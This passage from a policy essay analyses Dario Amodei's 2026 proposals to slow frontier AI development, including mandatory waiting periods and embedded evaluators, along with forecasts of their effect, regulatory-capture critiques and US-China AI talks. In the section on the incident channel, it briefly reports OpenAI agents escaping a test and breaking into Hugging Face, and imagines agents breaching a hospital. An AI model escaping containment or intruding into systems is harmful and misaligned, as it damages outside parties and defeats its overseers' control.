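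According to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by the evening. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed a slowdown two days before. Anthropic took the first step by itself. In October it announced that six people from METR had started working inside the company. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

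### The plan for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed that Congress require frontier companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

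Amodei's most original proposal is that after training a much stronger model, a lab should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to design the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The lab's engineers could test the new model straight away, but would have to use older models for design work until the wait ended. The wait would restrict the lab's own research, unlike the voluntary 30-day period in Trump's June order.

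If the rule lets a company sell a model during the wait, customers could use the model for AI research while the company could not. Those customers might include a Chinese lab using a false account. To prevent this, Congress would have to either extend the ban to customers, which would be hard to enforce, or delay the release as well.

The plan adds safety and oversight norms without suspending any. It resembles Hastings-Woodhouse's rules for a state project, but it applies to private companies and places the burden of proof differently. Her project would stop until its staff had shown that continuing was safe, while companies under Amodei's plan could mostly continue until the government objected. He wants such objections to follow a defined administrative process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which is understandable after the Pentagon's treatment of his company.

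He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### Slowing down while staying ahead of China

Amodei wants to slow American companies without letting China pass them, mainly by slowing China too. Shortly before signing the July letter, he warned that authoritarian states might overtake American companies and called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation (Willison, 2026). In November he backed the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. He also argues, according to the summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has to balance the danger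 from China against the danger from AI itself.

Critics concerned mainly with competition from China think slowing down is naive. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. The worry is reasonable, since Chinese companies have promised no similar delay and the American lead is probably only three to eight months. By one estimate, a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by about four months. If only American companies waited, they could lose half of their lead or all of it.

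The loss is smaller than it looks because Chinese labs that rely on distillation would probably improve more slowly if stronger American models came out later, and China's shortage of chips would hold back its own automated research. A wait of two or three months is therefore probably acceptable, provided that chip controls hold.

The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is longer than the United States' entire lead over China. To get that much time without falling behind, the United States would have to make its lead much longer or persuade China to slow down too. Amodei relies on chip controls to extend the lead and on diplomacy to persuade China, and neither is certain to work.

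Amodei also has critics who think he is too hostile to China. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of promoting an AI cold war and notes that he told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

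Bauschard's last question is the hardest for Amodei, who believes both that AI could escape human control and that it matters enormously which country leads. These beliefs are compatible if careful developers can keep control of AI and careless ones cannot. In that case, a lead is worth having only if the leader is careful, which is a reason to write the safety rules before trying to extend the lead.

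### Six weeks of delay, two or three days gained

Anthropic also took some steps alone. The main one, reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

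The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, calculated the effect of the six-week delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Most of the six weeks is not lost, because research and development continue. Researchers can keep running experiments and improving their algorithms with existing models, so the training run that starts in January can use what they learned since November. The delay also happens only once, at a single company. The figure depends on a model of how AI research speeds up, which nobody has been able to test, but the direction of the argument is convincing. The six weeks could still be useful if Anthropic fixes a serious security weakness in that time, a benefit that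 an estimate of dates would not show.

A waiting period achieves more because it applies to every new model and limits the research itself. The next table gives Lifland's median delays for the first two milestones. The figures for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's model of the same process.

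| Wait before each new model can help with AI research | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland's figures assume that the waits apply throughout the period in which AI is taking over the research. For the longer wait, he also generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A 60-day wait delays superintelligence by only about twice its length, even though a lab would go through several new models in that period. This is because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

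Amodei wants a delay of a year or two. If, as a rough guide, the delay grew in proportion to the wait imposed on each model, a one-year delay would require every model to wait almost six months. His proposed agency could impose that, but it would be twice the longest wait in his opening range.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared the September proposal to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the only safe thing is to stop. After seeing the 14-day offer, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Even if each 14-day wait counted in full, six would add up to only 84 days.

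Lifland is more favourable. He supports the risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and thinks even 14 days is useful practice. But since risk assessment is in a poor state, he doubts officials can reliably judge when a model is too dangerous, and would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. Because the American lead is much shorter than that, he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China was determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

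Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly because they differ on how hard they think alignment is. If a year or two of extra work would be enough, Amodei's plan, with a longer wait and strict chip controls, might nearly provide it. If alignment needs a decade, no plan that leaves China out can work, and the measures Anthropic has taken so far are tiny. Amodei calls the 14 days a "first small step". He reasonably argues that competitors would continue if Anthropic stopped alone, but that argument does not apply to a pause that the government imposes on every American company.

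### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Compulsory audits and resident evaluators cost money, and a rule that slows all companies tends to preserve their current ranking.

Some evidence supports the charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. In the September essay, Amodei himself said that one benefit of coordinated pacing was that companies would not have to sacrifice "commercial advantage". When he announced the training delay, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh, so investors do not seem to have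 expected the delay to cost the company much.

But other parts of the plan are hard to explain as self-protection. Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas, and he does not want compliance with the law to shield companies from lawsuits when they cause harm. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want both protections. The waiting period would also most affect the company with the best model for research, which in 2026 was often Anthropic. The rules apply to frontier companies, so they would barely affect start-ups that build products on other companies' models.

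A rule can benefit both a company and the public. The conflict of interest is a strong reason not to let Anthropic choose its evaluators or decide how long the wait should be, and Karpf's main point is that the industry should not police itself. A law with an independent agency would address his objection better than voluntary promises or the status quo.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI became a larger subject each month that autumn. During Xi's state visit to the United States in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Trump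 uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the American version does not commit either government to discussing superintelligence in particular.

The incident channel could help keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, much as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, officials could quickly tell Beijing that it was an accident. Amodei welcomed the channel. But neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what either country can train or lets inspectors into data centres.

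Within a week Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, but it is not clear what they agreed about AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and that Trump described a discussion of superintelligence without defining the term. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to address its security risks together and keep it under human control.

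Both reports could be true, because two governments can agree on minimum guardrails between themselves while one of them rejects global regulation. But a financial news site's summary is weak evidence for a new commitment, and the phrase is very vague. Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), refers more generally to an action plan for "strategic stability".

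The American rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the improvement in relations. Amodei's plan needs chip controls to protect the American lead, but it also needs Chinese cooperation to make a long slowdown possible. The controls might give Beijing a reason to bargain, since it badly wants the chips. They might also persuade Chinese leaders that American talk of safety is a way to keep China behind, and Amodei's own wish to stay ahead makes that suspicion harder to dispel.
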